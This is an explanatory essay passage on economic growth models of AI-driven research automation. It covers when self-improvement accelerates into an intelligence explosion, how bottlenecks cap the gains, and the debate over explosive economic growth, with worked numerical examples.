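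In a paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, published by Forethought in August 2026, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord points to human population growth as a case where such a loop did accelerate. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that, over the past million years, the population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. AI research might form a similar loop, with chips and software in place of births.

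### Adding AI capability

Cunningham and colleagues extend the Jones model by adding a variable *C* for the capability of AI systems. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute determine capability, which is an input to research alongside human labour. They hold human labour and training compute constant to find out whether progress can accelerate by itself.

Better algorithms now affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, as in the original model. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research.

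Suppose that efficiency rises by 1 per cent, with invented elasticities. If the direct elasticity of the yearly improvement to efficiency is 0.4, the yearly improvement rises by 0.4 per cent. If the elasticity of capability to efficiency is 0.5, capability rises by 0.5 per cent. If the elasticity of the yearly improvement to capability is 0.8, this adds another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent to the yearly improvement. The total rise is 0.8 per cent, because elasticities multiply along a chain of causes and the effects of separate chains add up.

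The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level of efficiency. Here the improvement has risen by 0.8 per cent and the level by 1 per cent, so the growth rate has fallen by about 0.2 per cent. It would have risen only if the total had been greater than one. This gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, where *E* is the total elasticity and *A*′ is short for d*A*/d*t*:

*E* = ε(*A* → *A*′) + ε(*A* → *C*) · ε(*C* → *A*′) > 1

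Each ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of the quantity after the arrow with respect to the quantity before it. The condition is that the direct effect of existing algorithms on new ones, plus their indirect effect through capability, must exceed one. In the Jones model the direct effect is 1 − β, so the indirect effect must exceed β, which means that AI systems must add to research faster than ideas get harder to find.

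Raising every capability score to the same power does not affect the condition. Squaring the scores, for example, would double the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency and halve the elasticity of research with respect to capability, leaving their product unchanged.

### A worked example

If the elasticities stay constant, the whole model reduces to a single law:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^*E*

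The constant *c* sets the initial pace. Cunningham and colleagues take a tripling of efficiency per year as their estimate of recent algorithmic progress. In continuous terms that is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10 a year. Starting from an efficiency of 1 and this growth rate, three values of *E* give the following results:

| | *E* = 0.7 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the 1st doubling | 8.4 months | 7.6 months | 6.8 months |
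| Length of the 5th doubling | 19 months | 7.6 months | 3.0 months |
| Length of the 10th doubling | 55 months | 7.6 months | 1.1 months |
| Efficiency after 1 year | 2.6 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Efficiency after 2 years | 5.4 | 9 | 36 |
| Efficiency after 3 years | 9.9 | 27 | 3.1 million |
| Time to a 1,024-fold gain | 21 years | 6.3 years | 2.7 years |

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2/2^*E* times as long as the one before. Going from 2 to 4 requires twice the gain of going from 1 to 2, but the yearly improvement is 2^*E* times as large at an efficiency of 2 as at 1. The ratio is 1.23 for *E* = 0.7, 1 for *E* = 1, and 0.81 for *E* = 1.3.

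When each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Here they take a total of 6.8 months divided by 1 − 0.81, or about three years. Efficiency in the model then becomes infinite, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. If *E* is constant, this happens for any value above one, but later for values closer to one. At *E* = 1.1, it happens after about nine years.

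At *E* = 0.7 the growth rate halves with every tenfold gain in efficiency, but in this model efficiency keeps rising and eventually passes any given level. "Fading" therefore refers to the growth rate, and productivity could grow without bound, in the weakest sense, even as self-improvement slows.

Growing inputs of human labour and compute can keep growth steady even when *E* is below one, as in the Jones model, so a decade of steady tripling would not be evidence that *E* equals one.

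### Why full automation is not enough

If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, as Good assumes, AI systems can do the research without human help, but *E* may still be one or less.

Imagine a laboratory in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Research labour is then *K* · *A*, where *K* is the computing power that runs the models. Putting this in place of *L* in the Jones equation gives

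d*A*/d*t* = δ · *K*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The total elasticity is now 1 + λ − β. It exceeds one only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as the return to research being above one.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, a laboratory that relies on a constant number of human researchers has an *E* of 0.2, and its growth rate falls by 43 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. Full automation raises *E* to 0.7 and reduces the fall to 19 per cent. The AI workforce then doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency does, but growth still slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the additional workers can make up for. If β were 0.2, the fully automated laboratory would have an *E* of 1.3, and its growth would speed up.

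Ord traces this way of modelling AI labour back to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999. He also notes a limitation that favours Good, which is that AI researchers in the equation become more numerous but never more intelligent. The equation therefore describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more useful, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen. The equation leaves open the empirical question of how much more a cleverer researcher discovers than an additional one of the same ability.

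Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable when AI systems can, on their own, make improvements that at least match those of human researchers at the same cost. Research that meets this definition may still not be automated, since a company might keep employing people because regulation requires it or because new methods spread slowly.

### A large speed-up without acceleration

Automation can still give progress a large one-time boost. Suppose that research becomes ten times as fast on the day the laboratory replaces its staff, and that *E* is 0.7 from then on. Efficiency, which had been tripling every year, rises 129-fold in the first year after the change, 6.7-fold in the second and 3.3-fold in the third. The growth rate falls from the first day and returns to its old level after 2.7 years. By then efficiency is more than 2,000 times as high as it was at the start, a gain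 that would have taken seven years at the old rate.

In the model, the growth rate jumps and then declines over a long period, without any self-sustaining acceleration. Someone who observed only the first year would probably mistakenly report an explosion.

Ord warns against taking comfort from this. If AI systems only compressed ten years of ordinary progress into each year, the curve would keep the same shape, but companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice and respond to problems.

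### Improvement takes time

The equations so far assume that every gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a better training method speeds up research only after someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time an improvement takes to feed back into research the generation time, by analogy with population growth. It varies with the kind of improvement. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while better methods of pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) take months. AI systems can revise a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work, in seconds.

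If the generation time is fixed, efficiency cannot become infinite by a given date under any growth rule, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each round adds the square of the current efficiency. Starting from 1, efficiency rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is far faster than exponential, but efficiency is finite after every round. In the continuous version of this model, where gains feed back instantly, efficiency would become infinite in the time the first round takes.

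The same correction changes the worked example. With *E* = 1.3, suppose that improvement happens in three-month rounds and that the gain in each round depends on efficiency at the start of that round. Efficiency is then about 120 times its initial value after three years, instead of 3.1 million times, and about 6,500 times after four years. It keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite.

Shrinking doubling times are therefore a poor sign that a process will reach infinity in a finite time. In the fifth round of the squaring example, efficiency doubles almost eleven times. If every round takes six months, efficiency doubles about every 17 days in that round, even though the rounds are not getting shorter.

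Forethought's paper proves that, when growth happens in rounds, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and efficiency must eventually pass every level. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on shorten too slowly, so efficiency stays finite at every date, however large the gain per round. Rounds that halve each time shorten fast enough, and efficiency then becomes infinite even if the gains are small and shrinking, as long as their sum grows without limit.

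In Solomonoff's 1985 model, computing speed doubles every two years while people design the chips. When AI systems take over the design work, the first doubling still takes two years, but it also doubles the speed of the designers. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computing speed becomes infinite four years after AI systems start designing the chips. The model leaves out the time it takes to build a factory and assumes that each doubling needs no more design work than the last.

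Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an AI system rewriting its own scaffold, improve only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the model also improves. He considers a course with four phases more plausible. Efficiency first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at the pace of AI research. Finally, efficiency levels off below some ceiling.

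This argument rests on a judgement about engineering, since no theorem sets a minimum length for a round of improvement. It also allows very fast growth. If every round doubles efficiency, six-month rounds multiply it by 4 in a year and one-month rounds by about 4,100. In practice, the length of the shortest possible round therefore matters more than whether some curve reaches infinity.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

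Even when feedback is instantaneous, growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity. The power law *c* · *A*^*E* hides this possibility. With a constant *E*, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord's counterexample is the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A* · log *A*

With each tenfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate here rises by the same amount, whereas at *E* = 1.3 it doubles. Suppose the growth rate is ln 3 per year when efficiency is 10, twice that at 100 and three times that at 1,000. Efficiency then goes from 10 to 100 in about a year and a half, to 10,000 in the next year and a half, and to 100 million in the year and a half after that. The exponent of ten doubles each time, and efficiency keeps growing forever without becoming infinite in finite time.

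Forethought's paper distinguishes the two kinds of growth by adding up the time that each small gain in efficiency takes. When efficiency improves by *f* units a year, a gain of one unit takes 1/*f* years. Efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the sum of these times over all future levels of efficiency is finite.

This equation's elasticity is 1 + 1/ln *A*, which is always above one but falls towards it as efficiency rises, from about 1.22 at an efficiency of 100 to 1.07 at a million. Growth therefore meets Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration at every moment, but an intelligence explosion never occurs. Under the power law, neither outcome occurs without the other.

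Ord suggests that such a law would arise if every AI researcher contributed in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because each benefits a little from the others' results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that, with instantaneous feedback, only a narrow range of equations lies between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push a real process out of that range. But if rounds of improvement have a minimum length, accelerating returns normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but still finite.

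### Several kinds of research at once

A single measure of efficiency leaves out the ways in which one field of research helps another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, includes these links in a general theory of innovation networks and applies the theory to AI. In the theory, research sectors have diminishing returns of their own but also help each other, and the resulting economic growth pays for further research.

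A network needs a table of elasticities in place of the single number *E*. Each entry gives the percentage by which one sector's yearly improvement rises when the level reached in some sector, the same or another, is 1 per cent higher. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this theory, use two sectors as an illustration. Training efficiency determines how capable a model is for a given amount of training compute, and inference efficiency determines how much work finished models do on given chips. With invented numbers, the table might look like this:

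| 1 per cent more of | Raises yearly gains in training efficiency by | Raises yearly gains in inference efficiency by |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | 0.7 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Inference efficiency | 0.4 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

Without the other, each sector's growth would fade, because a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the sector's own yearly gains by only 0.7 per cent in training and 0.6 per cent in inference. But it also raises the other sector's yearly gains by 0.4 per cent. If training efficiency rises by 1 per cent and inference efficiency by 0.88 per cent, yearly gains rise by 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.88, or 1.05 per cent, in training and by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.88, or 0.93 per cent, in inference. In both sectors, yearly gains rise by 1.05 times as much as efficiency, so growth accelerates in both.

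The factor of 1.05 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which all sectors respond when they move in the right proportions, and the dominant eigenvalue is the largest such factor. Davidson and colleagues show that a network accelerates on its own when its dominant eigenvalue exceeds one, so this eigenvalue replaces *E*.

A quicker test for two sectors is whether the product of the cross-effects exceeds the product of the amounts by which returns within each sector fall short of one. Here the first product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the network accelerates. If the cross-effects were 0.3 each, their product would be 0.09 and progress would fade. An economist who measured diminishing returns in each field separately could therefore conclude that acceleration is impossible even when the fields together can produce it.

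More capable models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this economic loop adds to that of the research loop, so their combined strength can exceed one even when neither loop's does alone. In principle, the economic loop could sustain acceleration without any help from AI researchers. The loop works for a single company if the company can buy more chips without driving up their price. For the world as a whole, it depends on how fast factories can expand, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

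### From better algorithms to more useful work

These conditions all concern algorithmic efficiency, but the productivity of AI labour depends on what models can do. Efficiency growth may accelerate even if productivity growth does not. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capabilities contribute to the research loop, while most paid work depends on broad ones.

The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of broad capability to efficiency. If that elasticity is constant, broad capability accelerates whenever efficiency does. But the elasticity may fall as efficiency rises, perhaps because better algorithms cannot replace missing data about messy practical work. Suppose that *E* is 1.2 and that the elasticity falls by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency. After a tenfold gain, efficiency is growing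 58 per cent faster than at the start, but the elasticity has halved, so broad capability is growing 21 per cent more slowly than at the start.

In general, the acceleration spreads beyond the laboratory only if the elasticity declines by less than the amount by which *E* exceeds one. Here the elasticity declines by 0.3 and *E* exceeds one by only 0.2, so the acceleration stays inside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than one in broad capabilities. They add that narrow progress could spill over, for example if AI systems that optimise benchmarks happened to discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

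### Predicting from a growth model

The models can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They show that full automation does not imply acceleration, and that growth can accelerate even with diminishing returns in every field. They also show where the disagreement lies. In a research note for METR, two of the economists who wrote the Cunningham paper say the most uncertain link is how much a gain in capability raises the rate of algorithmic progress. They call their own numbers a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

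Equations cannot supply the missing elasticity, and even a good measurement of it would describe only the present. The elasticity changes, for example, during what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which ends when the algorithms that AI systems have not improved account for most of the cost. Ord argues more generally that whether efficiency ever becomes infinite depends on its rate of improvement at all future levels. An elasticity measured over a limited range therefore cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. He still counts a measured elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below one as some evidence against it.

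Small errors in *E* also have large consequences near the threshold. In the worked example, efficiency after six months is 1.66 at *E* = 0.7, 1.73 at *E* = 1 and 1.82 at *E* = 1.3. Estimates of algorithmic progress are far too rough to distinguish these values, but two and a half years later they have grown to 9.9, 27 and 3.1 million.

The choice of scale can also create or remove an acceleration. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Algorithmic efficiency avoids this ambiguity because it is measured in computing power, where a halving is unambiguous. Broad capability has no such unit, and some measures of it can even become infinite after a small improvement. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its success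 rate rises only to 100 per cent, but the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite.

An equation built on a constant power of *A* cannot produce a ceiling. It applies the same diminishing returns at every scale, so progress may become very slow but never stops. Modellers have to add a limit, for example by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and grows until it cancels all further improvement. With a ceiling at about a thousand times the initial efficiency, the three cases in the worked example would end at the same level. Getting near it would take roughly three years at *E* = 1.3, six years at *E* = 1 and two decades at *E* = 0.7, or somewhat longer if growth slows on the approach.

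## Growth models: how one slow input caps the gains

The elasticities in these models can change as AI improves. When AI labour becomes abundant while another input stays scarce, each further gain in AI labour adds less than the one before. A drug company with a million AI chemists and ten laboratories can still run only ten laboratories' worth of experiments. The chemists' value depends on how far good thinking can replace experiments.

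### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is 0.5 and AI labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human labour, firms use 0.5 per cent more AI labour for each hour of human labour.

The standard production function with a constant σ is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. If AI labour *X* and human labour *H* have equal weight, output is

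*Y* = (½ · *X*^*r* + ½ · *H*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 2/(1/*X* + 1/*H*). With one unit of each input, output is 1. Ten units of AI labour raise it to 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.82, and a hundred units to 1.98. With an infinite supply of AI labour, 1/*X* falls to zero and output only doubles, to 2. As σ approaches one, the formula turns into *Y* = √(*X* · *H*), which has no cap.

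| Units of AI labour, with one unit of human labour | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.55 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 4.46 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1.35 | 2.00 | 7.76 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | No cap |

Every σ below one implies a cap on output, but the cap rises steeply as σ approaches one. At σ = 0.9 it is 512 times the starting output. Different values of σ are hard to tell apart when inputs change only a little. Doubling AI labour raises output by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 41 per cent at σ = 1, so economists who have seen only modest changes can easily mistake one value for the other.

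The same limit applies to time. Suppose a process takes ten days and AI can do nine days' worth of it instantly. The process then takes one day, so it is ten times as fast, and no improvement in the AI can make it faster than that. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Most of the speed-up comes early. If AI does its part only ten times as fast, the whole process takes 1.9 days, which is already 5.3 times as fast. After that, shortening the one day of work that AI can't do matters much more than improving the AI. An organisation might still increase its output by running many such processes side by side, if the people or equipment needed for that day of work aren't scarce.

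### Why spending moves to the slow tasks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. They treated production as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform, and automation as the transfer of tasks from people to machines. Their main result, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), is that bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

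Bottlenecks change how spending is divided between inputs. If σ is below one and an input becomes 1 per cent cheaper, its use rises by less than 1 per cent relative to the other input, so its share of spending falls. In the example with σ = 0.5, AI labour and human labour each account for half of all spending at the start. AI labour's share falls to 9 per cent when it is ten times as abundant, and to 1 per cent when it is a hundred times as abundant. Economists call this shift of spending towards slowly improving work Baumol's cost disease. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending is also the elasticity of output to that input. When AI labour is a hundred times as abundant, 1 per cent more of it therefore adds only 0.01 per cent to output.

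Automation pushes in the opposite direction, because machines receive more of the spending as they take over more tasks. Aghion and his co-authors found conditions under which the two effects cancel out. The economy then grows steadily, and the owners of machines receive well below 100 per cent of income, even if machines do almost every task.

American history roughly fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. They got the task figures by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was only half as fast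 as ChatGPT reported.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, calls the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones infers that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. In the published version, Jones (2026) adds that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but hasn't made us 100 million times as productive.

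Jones and Tonetti also work out what perfect automation of some tasks would add to today's economy. If the tasks account for a share *s* of costs and AI performs unlimited amounts of them, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. Unlimited software would therefore raise output by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They assume that a third of output pays for cognitive work that AI could do. Unlimited cognitive work of this kind would raise output by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3, by half at σ = 0.5, and more than threefold at σ = 0.75.

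These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, but in practice it keeps growing. Jones and Tonetti simulate this process, in which better machines lead to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks, in which case growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5 per cent a year.

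The paper is preliminary, and its timing is the most disputed part. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts Charles Jones's view that rapid gains in capability will add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because its author expects automation to come much earlier. The simulations also show that the past is a poor guide to the long run. In the slower one, whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always keep 3 per cent of them makes no visible difference for the next 75 years.

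### Bottlenecks in research

Weak links matter for self-improvement because research also consists of tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The machines include AI systems as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. In this model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how easily one task substitutes for another.

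People account for about two-thirds of research spending. If the remaining third all counts as machines, making them 1 per cent better speeds up research by about 0.33 per cent. Larger improvements bring proportionally smaller gains. In Benjamin Jones's model with σ = 0.5, machines that became infinitely good at everything they now do would make research 2.25 times as fast. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 1.5 with the same share and σ, because it holds the amount of human labour fixed. In Benjamin Jones's model, the laboratory no longer has to pay for machines, so it can spend its whole budget on people instead of two-thirds of it, which contributes another factor of 1.5.

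Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks from human researchers. The table shows the factor by which research would speed up at σ = 0.5 if AI were infinitely good at every task it performed. The second column assumes that all existing machines also become infinitely good. The third leaves half of the machine tasks unchanged, because better AI doesn't improve equipment such as microscopes. Jones gives the first row and the upper limits of 4 and 225, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

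| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | All machine tasks improve without limit | Half of machine tasks stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25 per cent | 4 | 2.25 |
| 90 per cent | 225 | 18 |
| 99 per cent | 22,500 | 33 |
| All | No cap | 36 |

Equipment barely matters while people still do most of the research, but it becomes the main constraint once AI has replaced them. The potential gains therefore differ by field. Jones expects that superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly, because so much of that work is experimental.

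AI research lies somewhere in between, because it needs no wet laboratories but does need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, together with high-quality data and the human "taste" that AI agents may lack. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, using data from AI companies.

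Jones's multiples also describe only the initial jump in research speed for a given budget. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, the pace then declines, as in the Jones growth model.

### Growth spurts

Even in a fully automated laboratory, AI may be better at improving some algorithms than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, generating practice problems and adjusting the model's weights. The computing costs of the two add up, so

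1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

where *A* is the overall efficiency, *A*₁ the efficiency of adjusting the weights and *A*₂ that of generating problems. AI systems improve only *A*₂. In the following invented case, generating problems uses 99 per cent of the computing at first, and the growth rate of *A*₂ doubles with every tenfold gain:

| Gain in generating problems | Growth rate of that process | Its share of computing | Overall gain | Overall growth rate |
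|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 99% | 1 | 9.9% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 91% | 9.2 | 18% |
| 100-fold | 40% | 50% | 50 | 20% |
| 1,000-fold | 80% | 9% | 91 | 7.2% |
| 10,000-fold | 160% | 1% | 99 | 1.6% |

Overall growth doubles and then collapses, although AI systems are improving their part of the work faster than ever. Anyone who measured the feedback loop during the first tenfold gain would correctly find self-sustaining acceleration. But overall efficiency cannot rise more than a hundredfold unless something also improves the way the weights are adjusted. The table somewhat overstates the gains, because problem generation accelerates only if AI systems become more capable, and they improve little once overall efficiency stalls.

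Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, for example in making a finished model run faster. It may help less with a model's architecture, the basic layout of its neural network, because testing a new one takes a lot of resources. If AI systems later learn to improve the slow parts too, another spurt of growth can begin.

### Acceleration that stays narrow

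The gap between narrow and broad capabilities can produce a similar result in the wider economy, because the research loop needs only the narrow ones. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that scaling alone could take AI past human researchers on such problems, but not in practical work for which data are lacking.

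Even a narrow acceleration may cover many tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to extend to other tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming, and to affect the economy very unevenly. If unlimited software would add only about 2 per cent to American output, as the weak-links formula implies, an explosion confined to programming might barely show up in the growth statistics. A firm whose programmers write far more code may not release many more products if testing and review remain slow.

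However, the formula may understate the effect of narrow capabilities. It treats software as something the economy uses up in production and leaves out the possibility that AI programmers will find ways to automate other tasks. A speed-up in one narrow area becomes economically important when it starts to remove weak links elsewhere.

### Buying more of the scarce input

A company that is short of chips or data can use its growing revenue to buy more, so the economic loop may ease the bottleneck. To add this loop to the research loop, Cunningham and colleagues divide the strength of every loop that runs through algorithms by one minus the direct effect of existing algorithms on new ones. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds one.

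With the invented elasticities from the earlier example, the research loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8/(1 − 0.4), or 0.67, which is too weak on its own. Suppose also that 1 per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, that 1 per cent more training compute and data raise capability by 0.4 per cent, and that 1 per cent more compute for experiments and AI researchers raises the yearly improvement by 0.4 per cent:

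| Loop | Strength |
|---|---|
| Algorithms → capability → algorithms | 0.67 |
| Capability → revenue → training compute and data → capability | 0.20 |
| Capability → revenue → research compute → algorithms → capability | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.03 |

With these numbers, money makes progress accelerate when it would otherwise fade. But weak links also make revenue respond less to capability, since customers spend a smaller share of their budgets on an input that has become abundant. If 1 per cent more capability raised revenue by only 0.4 per cent, the total would drop to 0.96 and progress would fade.

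The condition also assumes that investment in chips and data rises in proportion to revenue. For the economy as a whole, whether this holds depends on how quickly factories can multiply.

### How fast a fully automated economy could grow

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis revised in May 2026, estimates this speed from American input-output tables, the official statistics on what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers buy ore and electricity, for example, and machine-builders buy steel. The analysis adds data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. It then assumes that AI and robots do all the work and calculates the fastest the whole system can expand.

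The principle is simple in an economy with only one product. If machines worth 100 dollars produce 70 dollars' worth of new machines a year and 10 dollars' worth wear out, the stock can grow by 60 per cent a year, as long as nobody consumes anything. The actual calculation gives a similar rate, 61 per cent, if labour is free and factories run the hours they run today. The next table shows the results if they run around the clock, apart from realistic breaks for maintenance, and adds the complications one at a time:

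| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 85% | 10 months |
| Robots and computing have to be built | 79% | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 70% | 12 months |
| New equipment takes one month and buildings six months to become useful | 59% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

(The growth rates are continuous, so 85 per cent a year means doubling in less than a year.)

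The analysis assumes that a humanoid robot costs 30,000 dollars to make and does work worth about 260,000 dollars a year, but fast growth does not depend on robots being this cheap. If they cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy in the second row would still double in a year and a half. Energy is a bigger obstacle. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil, and switching to solar power with batteries would cut the growth rate in the second row from 79 to 45 per cent.

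The rates also apply to a very different economy from today's. Machinery, now 1 per cent of output, would make up 17 per cent, and construction would grow from 5 to about 20 per cent. According to the analysis, the change would take several years.

Its most important assumption is full automation, which removes every weak link that depends on human labour. *The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. This seems largely right, but even a small exception would eventually stop explosive growth. If each unit of output still needed a twentieth of the human labour it needs now, and nothing could replace that labour, output could grow at most 20-fold. The economy would reach that limit in about five to nine years at the last two doubling times in the table.

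The calculation is also of little use for understanding the productivity of AI labour itself, because it holds technology constant. A robot or chip produces no more after ten years than on the first day. Output per person rises because there are more robots and chips, and it grows at the same rate every year.

### The dispute over explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine what happens when technology also improves. Like Davidson, they set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 per cent a year, but they measure growth from the previous peak in world output. The strongest published reply, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), accepts that AI will transform the economy but doubts that growth could stay at 30 per cent.

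Human labour is the one major input that investment cannot quickly increase. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if AI can replace it, investment can increase workers and machines together, and the larger economy can also afford more research. They use an estimate of 0.32 for the return to research, taken from a study of the American economy. With that estimate, growth accelerates if the elasticity of output to all the inputs that investment can increase exceeds 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. This means that doubling those inputs must raise output by more than about 60 per cent, before counting any new technology.

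The Foundation objects that such models are notoriously sensitive to small changes in their assumptions, and that the return to research will probably drift towards zero instead of staying at 0.32. If the return fell to 0.1, the elasticity would have to exceed 0.9. If it fell to zero, the elasticity would have to exceed one, so doubling all the inputs would have to more than double output. Copying every factory and worker should roughly double output, but not if land or some other fixed input becomes scarce. The argument therefore has a comfortable margin only as long as research keeps yielding returns.

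Erdil and Besiroglu make a separate argument that doesn't depend on technological progress. They estimate that the computing needed to match an average American worker might cost about 15,000 dollars. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could add AI workers and other capital fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. The price depends on how much computing the human brain does, which nobody knows well. At the high end of the estimates, an AI worker would cost ten times as much, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Falling hardware prices would gradually reduce the investment needed.

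The Foundation doubts that so many additional workers would find equally useful things to do. Someone who owns dozens of cars still has only 24 hours a day to drive them. A pizzeria can get more efficient as it grows, but at some point its customers want hamburgers instead, and what it learned about pizza may not help. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that growth without new technology is harder if it has to come from richer consumption, not just more consumers. But they answer that most people are far from that limit. Raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new inventions.

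People may also prefer some services to come from other people. The Foundation notes that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn more than 17 dollars an hour. How much this slows growth depends on the share of work that stays human and on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could rise if AI did unlimited amounts of all other work and people moved into the human-only jobs:

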